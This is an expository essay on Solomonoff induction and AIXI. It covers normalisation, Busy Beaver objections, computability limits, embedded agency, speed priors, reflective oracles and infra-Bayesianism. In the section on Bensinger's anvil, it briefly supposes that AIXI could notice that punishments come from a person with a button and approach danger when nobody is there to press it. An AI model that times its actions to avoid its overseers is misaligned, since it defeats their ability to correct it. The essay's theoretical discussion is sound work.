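The bound on total loss does not guarantee good predictions for orb B, because M could in principle do worse than the copying program on B's digits if it did better on A's. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) study sequences of this kind, in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. They note that any child would quickly learn the pattern, but that Solomonoff's original convergence theorem applies only if a computable process generates the whole sequence.

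The same problem arises in machine learning. A program that learns to recognise handwriting receives an image, then its label, then another image and its label. The label may depend on the image in a simple way even if no computable law governs which images arrive.

Whether M learns the pattern depends on what happens to the probability it reserves for programs that stop producing output. Normalising M means dividing its probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum, so they add up to one. In the toy machine described earlier, the probabilities after a first 0 were 4/7 and 2/7, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3. Normalising never lowers the probability of a sequence, so the log-loss bound still holds.

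Lattimore and colleagues prove that normalised M learns every computable sub-pattern. They consider programs that, at each point in the sequence, either predict the next bit or decline to. If such a program makes infinitely many predictions and all are correct, the probability that normalised M gives to the correct bit at those points tends to one. Normalised M would therefore become almost certain of orb B's digits.

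Without normalisation, M can fail. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence with copied digits on which M repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to the sequence ending, so its probability for the copied digit does not converge to one. Its total loss on the copied digits is therefore infinite. Since the theorem still limits its overall loss, M must compensate by predicting the other digits better than coin-tossing would. Even so, M eventually always gives the correct value of a copied digit a higher probability than the wrong one.

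The proof requires the predictor to be a program that always either predicts or declines to. A predictor that runs each program in question, and predicts that the box will answer "halts" if the program stops, doesn't meet this requirement. All its predictions are correct, but when a program runs forever, the predictor never declines to predict. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for predictors like this. They also leave open how quickly normalised M learns a sub-pattern, and whether it can learn one that involves chance.

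### The Busy Beaver sequence

Dai looked for cases in which a computable human would still do better than M. One case, which Dai raised in the discussion of *Complexity and Intelligence*, uses the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take, starting on a blank tape, before it stops. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The numbers eventually outgrow every computable function. Anyone who could compute BB(n) could run any such machine for that many steps to find out whether it ever stops.

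Suppose a sequence consists of BB(1) ones, then a zero, then BB(2) ones, then a zero, and so on, and a predictor gives the probability after each symbol that another zero will ever appear. A long enough run of ones rules out every short program that predicted another zero. The long programs that still predict one have little weight compared with a program that prints only ones from then on. As the runs get longer, the probability M assigns to another zero therefore falls arbitrarily close to 0, even though another zero always appears. A mathematician who suspected that these were Busy Beaver numbers would keep the probability above some fixed positive level.

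Yudkowsky responded by asking the mathematician for the probability that the *next* symbol is a zero. The mathematician doesn't know when the run will end, so this probability has to shrink too. If the mathematician's answers are computable, M includes them.

M even includes forecasters that assign probability 1 to another zero eventually coming. Suppose one gives a zero probability 1/2 at the start of a run of ones, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The probability of m ones in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which is 1/(m + 1) and shrinks to zero as m grows. On the run of 47,176,870 ones, this forecaster loses about 25.5 bits, and then another 25.5 when the zero arrives. During the run, it loses weight relative to the program that prints only ones. When the zero arrives, that program is ruled out and the forecaster regains weight.

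Dai replied that the mathematician would not count each further 1 as evidence against the Busy Beaver hypothesis, and would conclude only that the next Busy Beaver number was larger than expected. But this reasoning has a limit, because under ordinary probability theory, someone who is certain that a 0 will come must also think it will probably come within some particular number of steps.

Dai's example exposes a mistake in M's predictions about the unbounded future. But the log-loss theorem covers predictions of the next symbol, and no computable forecaster can beat M's total log loss on those by more than a constant.

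### An adversary with a hypercomputer

Dai next proposed a contest that counts correct guesses. A being with a hypercomputer works out which symbol M gives the higher probability and always makes the other one come next, so M's guesses are all wrong. A player who always guesses 0 is right whenever M guesses 1. This happens infinitely often, because if M guessed 0 forever after some point, every later symbol would be 1, and M would eventually switch to guessing 1. A very simple strategy therefore beats M by an unlimited margin.

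Yudkowsky objected that log loss is the right way to score predictions. By that measure, M does almost as well as a coin-tosser. If the rule "both symbols have probability one half" has weight 2^(−10), M can lose at most 10 bits more than a coin-tosser in total. The adversary always picks the symbol to which M gives the lower probability, so M never does better than the coin-tosser on any symbol. Whenever M gives the actual symbol a probability of 0.4 or less, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than the coin-tosser, so this can happen at most 31 times. M's probabilities approach one half, although the symbol it rates as more likely is always the wrong one.

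Even a small margin may matter to someone who has to act on the guess. In Yudkowsky's version, there is a lady behind one door and a tiger behind another, and the environment always puts the tiger behind the door the agent will choose. But an environment that can predict an agent perfectly can do this whatever the agent's prior. An agent could protect itself by tossing a coin if the environment couldn't predict the toss. The example shows that good log loss does not guarantee good decisions, but it gives no reason to think another prior would be safer against such an adversary.

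### Bets with uncomputable stakes

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case. Dai answered that a computable person can reason about probabilities they can't compute. Suppose someone thinks the next symbol has a 1/BB(100) probability of being zero, and a correct bet on zero pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100). The person can prove, without knowing either number, that this is greater than one, so the bet is worth more than a sure payment of one.

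Any single Busy Beaver number is computable, because some program prints it. A program that simulates the record-holding 100-state machine and counts its steps needs roughly 1,700 bits plus a constant. But no program much shorter than 2^100 bits can print BB(2^100). Although people can refer to that number by its very short name in an argument, M can use it only through a program that computes it.

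Abram Demski suggested calling such beliefs incompletely specified, since the person's logic can prove only some facts about them. Dai accepted that this way of reasoning gives no answer when the person can't prove which of two choices has the higher expected payoff. In that case, they need a theory of how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, and Dai didn't have one.

Dai then described a betting game without an adversary. The sequence now uses BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, again as runs of ones separated by zeros. In each round, a player can bet on zero or one. A bet on zero pays 1 if the symbol is a zero and nothing otherwise, while a bet on one always pays 2^(−100). Betting on zero is worthwhile only if the probability of a zero is greater than 2^(−100).

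A human who recognises the sequence bets on one in every round after the first few. Betting on one throughout the run earns BB(2^(n+1))/2^100 units, vastly more than the single unit they would earn by waiting for the next zero.

An agent that maximises its expected payoff under M keeps betting on zero in the wrong rounds. After the run of BB(2^n) ones, it gives a probability above 2^(−100) to the next zero arriving at some easily described point, such as round 2 × BB(2^n), so it bets on zero there and loses. When the zero finally comes, the agent does not bet on it, because its position is too hard to describe. The human's lead increases with every run and grows without limit.

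This does not contradict the log-loss theorem. Giving a probability of 2^(−99) to a zero that doesn't come adds less than 2^(−98) bits of log loss, but the bet depends on that tiny probability.

The lead is also small compared with the winnings. There are fewer than 2^100 descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the agent loses less than one unit per run on bets in rounds with such descriptions, while each player's winnings soon become astronomically large. Dai anticipated this and proposed replacing the Busy Beaver numbers with a sequence that grows slowly. Each new term is the smallest number that no program of 100 bits or less can compute from the earlier terms. This would make the bad bets a larger share of the total.

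It is also unclear how the human knows what the sequence is. Someone who saw a few zeros followed by an enormous run of ones could mistake many computable sequences for Busy Beaver numbers. An agent that gave the Busy Beaver hypothesis more weight would do better in Dai's game but worse in some games that look just like it. Yudkowsky later allowed that someone who reasoned in symbolic logic might make better decisions in a world with hypercomputers, though not better predictions of what they would observe. That seems right about Dai's game. The game shows that an agent using M can lose to a computable human, but the loss depends on payoffs that reward extreme precision about very small probabilities.

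### Rivals with a hypercomputer

The defence of M assumes that M's rivals are computable. Dai pointed out that a human with access to uncomputable physics could "start thinking uncomputable thoughts", and so might beat M.

The lead that a person with a working halting oracle has over M depends on the data. The person can predict the alien box's answers perfectly, but M does almost as well, so after a million answers the person leads by only about 20 bits plus a constant. The person can also use the oracle to work out each digit of Ω, while M predicts those digits no better than chance, so after a million digits the person leads by about a million bits.

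The lead depends on the person keeping the oracle's answers private. If M sees the person's calculation of each digit before predicting it, the person serves the same role as orb A, and normalised M learns to copy the person. Dai similarly suggested that an agent, though unable to change its prior, might build and consult a hypercomputer, and that the two together would behave like a reasoner with an uncomputable prior.

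Demski drew a different lesson from Yudkowsky's reply. A computer can only run a computable approximation of a better prior, and M already includes that approximation. A richer prior could still have other advantages, such as explicitly recognising an oracle, but its computable version could never beat M by more than a constant.

### Why nobody can use the winning predictor

Demski's argument also applies to M, because running M on a computer requires approximating it too. The theorem's guarantee that M will predict about as well as any computable predictor doesn't extend to a computable approximation of M.

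No computable predictor can have this guarantee. For any such predictor, Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence on which the predictor never assigns the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit per symbol. Another program predicts that sequence perfectly, so after a million symbols the predictor is at least a million bits behind.

Solomonoff and Levin's framework offers a possible way out by widening the class of predictors to those based on semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. M belongs to this wider class and never falls far behind any other predictor in it. But each of M's predictions is a ratio of two of its values, and Sterkenburg gives a simple proof that no program can approximate these ratios from below.

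Suppose such an approximation existed. A program could then use it to search for a number of ones after which M gives another one a probability above a half. The search must succeed eventually, because M learns the sequence of all ones. The program writes that many ones, adds a zero, and repeats the search from there. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should learn it. But M never does, because it gives a one a probability above a half just before every zero. The approximation therefore cannot exist.

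A program can still produce estimates that eventually settle on M's predictions, though they may move up and down on the way. Someone who has to predict today must decide when to stop and use the current estimate. If the rule for stopping is computable, the whole method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it; otherwise, no computer can carry it out.

Widening the class again to include every predictor that a program can approximate in this looser sense does not avoid Putnam's argument, which still works if the person constructing the sequence has a halting oracle. With stronger oracles, it works at every higher level too.

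Dai's adversary repeats Putnam's construction one level up, using a hypercomputer to make every guess of M's wrong. If the aliens' box were real, its owner could use it to calculate M's predictions to any desired accuracy. But someone else could use the same kind of box to construct a sequence that M never learns, and a third person with a box could predict that sequence perfectly. Nobody in a computable world can run M, although it keeps up with every rival that anyone there could build. People with halting oracles could run M, but some of their other methods would beat it.

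## AIXI and bounded agents: priors that leave out the reasoner

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as an ideal of what an artificial intelligence could do with unlimited computing power. In each cycle, the agent takes an action a, and its environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. If the agent runs for m cycles, AIXI picks its action in cycle t by this rule:

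a_t = argmax(a_t) Σ(e_t) max(a_(t+1)) Σ(e_(t+1)) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_t + … + r_m] × ξ(e_1…e_m given a_1…a_m)

ξ is AIXI's version of M. It gives the probability of a sequence of percepts if the agent takes a particular sequence of actions. Each Σ adds up the percepts that might come next, weighted by their probability. Each max assumes that the agent will then take the best action in light of what it has seen, and argmax selects the action with the highest total. Dividing by the probability of the percepts so far would turn the total into an expected reward, but would not change which action is best.

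Suppose two cycles remain. The left lever always pays 0.6. The right lever either always pays 1 or always pays nothing, with equal probability. Pulling left twice earns 1.2. Pulling right first earns 2 in total if that lever pays, and 0.6 if it doesn't, because the agent then switches to left. The average is 1.3, so AIXI tries the right lever first, even though left has the higher expected reward in the first cycle.

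### Which worlds AIXI considers

Like M, ξ is a weighted average that favours short descriptions, but it averages over environments. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines an environment as a rule that gives a probability to every finite sequence of percepts, for every sequence of actions. A program must be able to approximate these probabilities from below, and a percept can't depend on later actions. As with M, the probabilities may add up to less than one, because an environment may end. These environments include every computable world.

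The mixture ξ is in the class, just as M is in its own class, but Sterkenburg proved that M's predictions are not in M's class. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves the same thing using the sequence of copied digits that M fails to learn.

AIXI is harder to compute than M's predictions because it also has to choose. If two actions are equally good, better and better estimates of their values never reveal the tie. Leike and Hutter measure the difficulty by the kind of oracle that would be enough to run AIXI. A second-level oracle solves the halting problem for programs that can consult an ordinary halting oracle, and a third-level oracle solves it for programs that can consult a second-level one. For an agent with no fixed lifetime, they find these upper limits:

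| Definition of AIXI | To come close to the best action | To find the best action exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Original: counts rewards only in histories that go on forever | Second-level oracle | Third-level oracle |
| Revised: counts every reward received | Halting oracle | Second-level oracle |

No version of AIXI is computable. If one were, a program could compute its every move, give it no reward as long as it made those moves, and give it a reward of 1 per cycle forever once it deviated. That program would be one of AIXI's hypotheses, with some positive weight w. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from making those moves, while deviating would have an expected value of at least w. It would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program had computed its moves.

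AIXI's prior can therefore leave out a world whose laws are otherwise ordinary. Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player's environment includes the other player. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that such an environment falls outside AIXI's hypotheses, because AIXI is too hard to compute. In practice, the environment may still be among them. If the second AIXI always showed heads, for example, a very short program would predict it perfectly. But the usual proofs that AIXI learns its environment assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and nothing guarantees that it is.

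### The anvil

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, use the term "naturalized induction" for the problem of building a reasoner that treats itself as a physical part of the world. Rob Bensinger presents the problem in *The Problem with AIXI*, a forum post written as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. He rejects Solomonoff induction as a foundation for AI because "it's Cartesian", not because it's "an uncomputable idealization". Like the mind in Descartes's philosophy, AIXI is outside the physical world and exchanges only percepts and actions with it.

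In Bensinger's best-known example, AIXI controls a robot and drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens, expecting to go on receiving percepts afterwards. AIXI's defender suggests adding programs that halt, to represent death. Bensinger replies that a program that fits all past percepts and then halts needs an extra rule, so simpler programs that continue will have more weight. The defender also suggests punishing AIXI whenever it approaches something dangerous, such as a cliff. But AIXI might notice that the punishments come from a person with a button, and try the cliff when nobody is there to press it.

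An AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and forever receiving a blank observation with a fixed low reward, which AIXI can predict. The specialist added that any learning agent may fail to realise that anvils are dangerous before it has evidence, and that probably no agent can understand itself completely.

The specialist seems right about percepts. Leike and Hutter's class even includes environments that end, and since rewards are never negative, an ending is no better than the worst possible future. A blank future may not need an extra rule either, because a program that simulates the laboratory and reads the signal on the camera's cable will output a constant signal once the anvil has cut the cable.

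Actions are more of a problem, because AIXI's hypotheses all take its future actions as an input from outside. Suppose the anvil crushes the processor but leaves the camera and the robot's arm intact. A program that feeds the actions straight to the simulated arm predicts that the arm will keep carrying them out, while one that feeds them in at the processor predicts that the arm will stop. Both programs predict the same percepts until the processor breaks, so nothing AIXI sees before then changes their relative odds. People know what having their brain crushed would do to them because they have seen it happen to others and take themselves to be similar. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't make this inference, because it doesn't count itself among the agents it observes.

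AIXI gives the right hypothesis about the anvil some weight but may get the evidence too late, whereas in Bostrom's problem no amount of evidence is enough. Both problems arise with AIXI's own hardware. A working AIXI would be a hypercomputer, so the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false in any world that contained one. But AIXI would give zero probability to any law that fully described its processor, so it would be certain that machines like itself do not exist.

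Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI predicts both its actions and its percepts with a single universal distribution, as if the same laws produced both. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, it fails to learn an environment that returns each action as the next percept. This is Lattimore and colleagues' result about copied digits in a new setting, and normalisation again solves the problem if the environment is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

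### Limits on computing time

Even a computable agent can need too much computation to be included in its own prior. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, chooses among decision-making programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. This takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle, which is more than 10^300 if l is 1,000. AIXItl therefore takes far too many steps to be one of the programs it considers, and so does any second AIXItl it meets, as *The Problem with AIXI* points out.

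The time limit also prevents AIXItl from predicting some ordinary, computable processes. Suppose t is 10^15 and a data centre performs 10^18 steps between two observations. None of AIXItl's programs can repeat that calculation within a cycle, so unless there is a shortcut, AIXItl can only guess the result.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior replaces the strict limit with a penalty on computing time. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he imagines a programmer who runs all possible universes and is less likely to continue a computation the longer it takes. The universes that take more than about n steps to compute, even by the fastest method, together have a prior probability of about 1/n. M has no such penalty, so a short program that runs for 2^100 steps can have a high weight.

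The penalty is mild for large but ordinary computations. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second for a year completes about 2^85 steps, so the penalty is about 85 bits, which a few dozen bytes of data could outweigh. But a computation that never ends gets no weight in the limit. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber uses this to predict that the universe will not get many times older than it is now, and that apparently random events such as radioactive decay come from a fast pseudorandom generator.

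Schmidhuber also predicts that large-scale quantum computers, of the kind that could break codes, will not work well. *The New AI* says this is because they would need exponentially growing resources in interfering "parallel universes". The lecture makes an exception for machines that simulate quantum systems. Google's "Quantum Echoes" experiment of October 2025 ran about 13,000 times faster than Google's estimate for a leading supercomputer, but it falls under this exception because its task was to simulate a quantum system. Another Google experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, counts more directly against the prediction. Errors became rarer as more physical qubits protected a single unit of quantum information, which is what a large quantum computer would need. Neither experiment broke a code, so neither settles whether the prediction is correct.

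An agent with the speed prior could still learn to predict a code-breaking quantum computer. Factoring a 2,048-bit number by the best known classical method takes very roughly 2^112 steps, which the prior penalizes by about 112 bits. Each of the two factors is about 1,024 bits long. After seeing one correct answer, the agent would consider an enormous classical calculation far more likely than a lucky guess. It might never accept the quantum explanation, but it would expect the next answer to be correct.

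Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant of the speed prior that can predict sequences whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length). Computing the variant takes doubly exponential time, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a world that contains a machine running it.

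### Approximations that never agree

Defenders of M often answer two objections separately. The first is that M depends on the choice of universal machine. They reply that different versions of M almost surely converge as data comes in, because anything with positive probability under one version has positive probability under the others. The second is that nobody can compute M, and they reply that one can use a computable approximation.

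These replies conflict. Putnam's argument implies that every computable probability distribution gives zero probability to some infinite sequence that a program could produce. Two approximations may rule out different sequences. Suppose that one approximation, P, gives zero probability to a sequence D, while another, Q, gives it one percent. If both are updated on the same data, and the data follow D, the probability that they will do so forever approaches one under Q but stays at zero under P.

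If designers required approximations to rule out the same sequences, their choice of what to rule out would be an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and M was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Any AI built with a computable prior will give zero probability to some computable worlds, so Bostrom's worry applies even if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true.

### Reflective oracles

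Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering questions of the form "Does machine T, given input x, output the symbol A with probability greater than p?" The machines can use random bits and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

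The random answers avoid the usual contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine will output A with probability greater than one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs A exactly half the time, and the oracle has made no error.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use such an oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy. The class also contains the best strategies for agents whose priors cover it, so these agents can give one another's strategies positive probability. They also consider agents that repeatedly draw a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act on it for a while.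 Even if these agents start without knowing the rules of a computable game, they come ever closer to playing best responses to one another.

A program can approximate a suitably chosen reflective oracle, with estimates that eventually settle on the right answers. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But they think it is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement.

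Reflective AIXI can believe in some uncomputable processes, including other agents like itself, but that doesn't mean it could believe in the alien box. Suppose a machine runs a program and outputs A if the program stops. If the program stops, the oracle must assign A probability one. If the program runs forever, the machine outputs nothing, and the oracle may assign A any probability, including one. A probability of one therefore doesn't show that the program stops. Some reflective oracles might contain the answers to the halting problem, but the definition doesn't require them to. If a program can approximate the oracle, the prior gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for programs with halting oracles.

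### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, drops the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected reward across the set, so it needs to know only that the set contains the true distribution.

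For the two orbs in the prediction contests, one infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all worlds in which orb B copies orb A, whatever A does. This set includes the world in which A shows the digits of Ω. An agent that adopts this hypothesis can bet confidently on B without a theory of A.

In 2021 Kosoy proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism as a formal theory of naturalized induction. Its hypotheses concern both the physical world and the outputs of programs, so an agent can consider whether the universe is running the agent's program. Wyeth and Hutter set it aside as a more extreme departure from AIXI. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much a learner of this general kind loses while it finds out which set of probability distributions is right, even if an adversary chooses from within the set.

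Such an agent could learn to rely on many of the alien box's answers. For example, it could consider the hypothesis that no program the box labels "never halts" will ever stop. The agent can test this by running those programs, and any that stopped would refute it. A genuine oracle satisfies the hypothesis, but so does a useless box that labels every program "halts".

No hypothesis that a program can test in this way fits only the genuine oracle. If one did, a program could solve the halting problem by ruling out possible records of the box's answers until all the remaining records agreed on the nth answer, for any n. An infra-Bayesian agent with only testable hypotheses can therefore leave open whether the box is an oracle and act on many of its answers, but it can't become confident that the box is one. To become confident, the agent would need a hypothesis that no program can test, and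 its designers would again have to decide how strong an oracle to allow.
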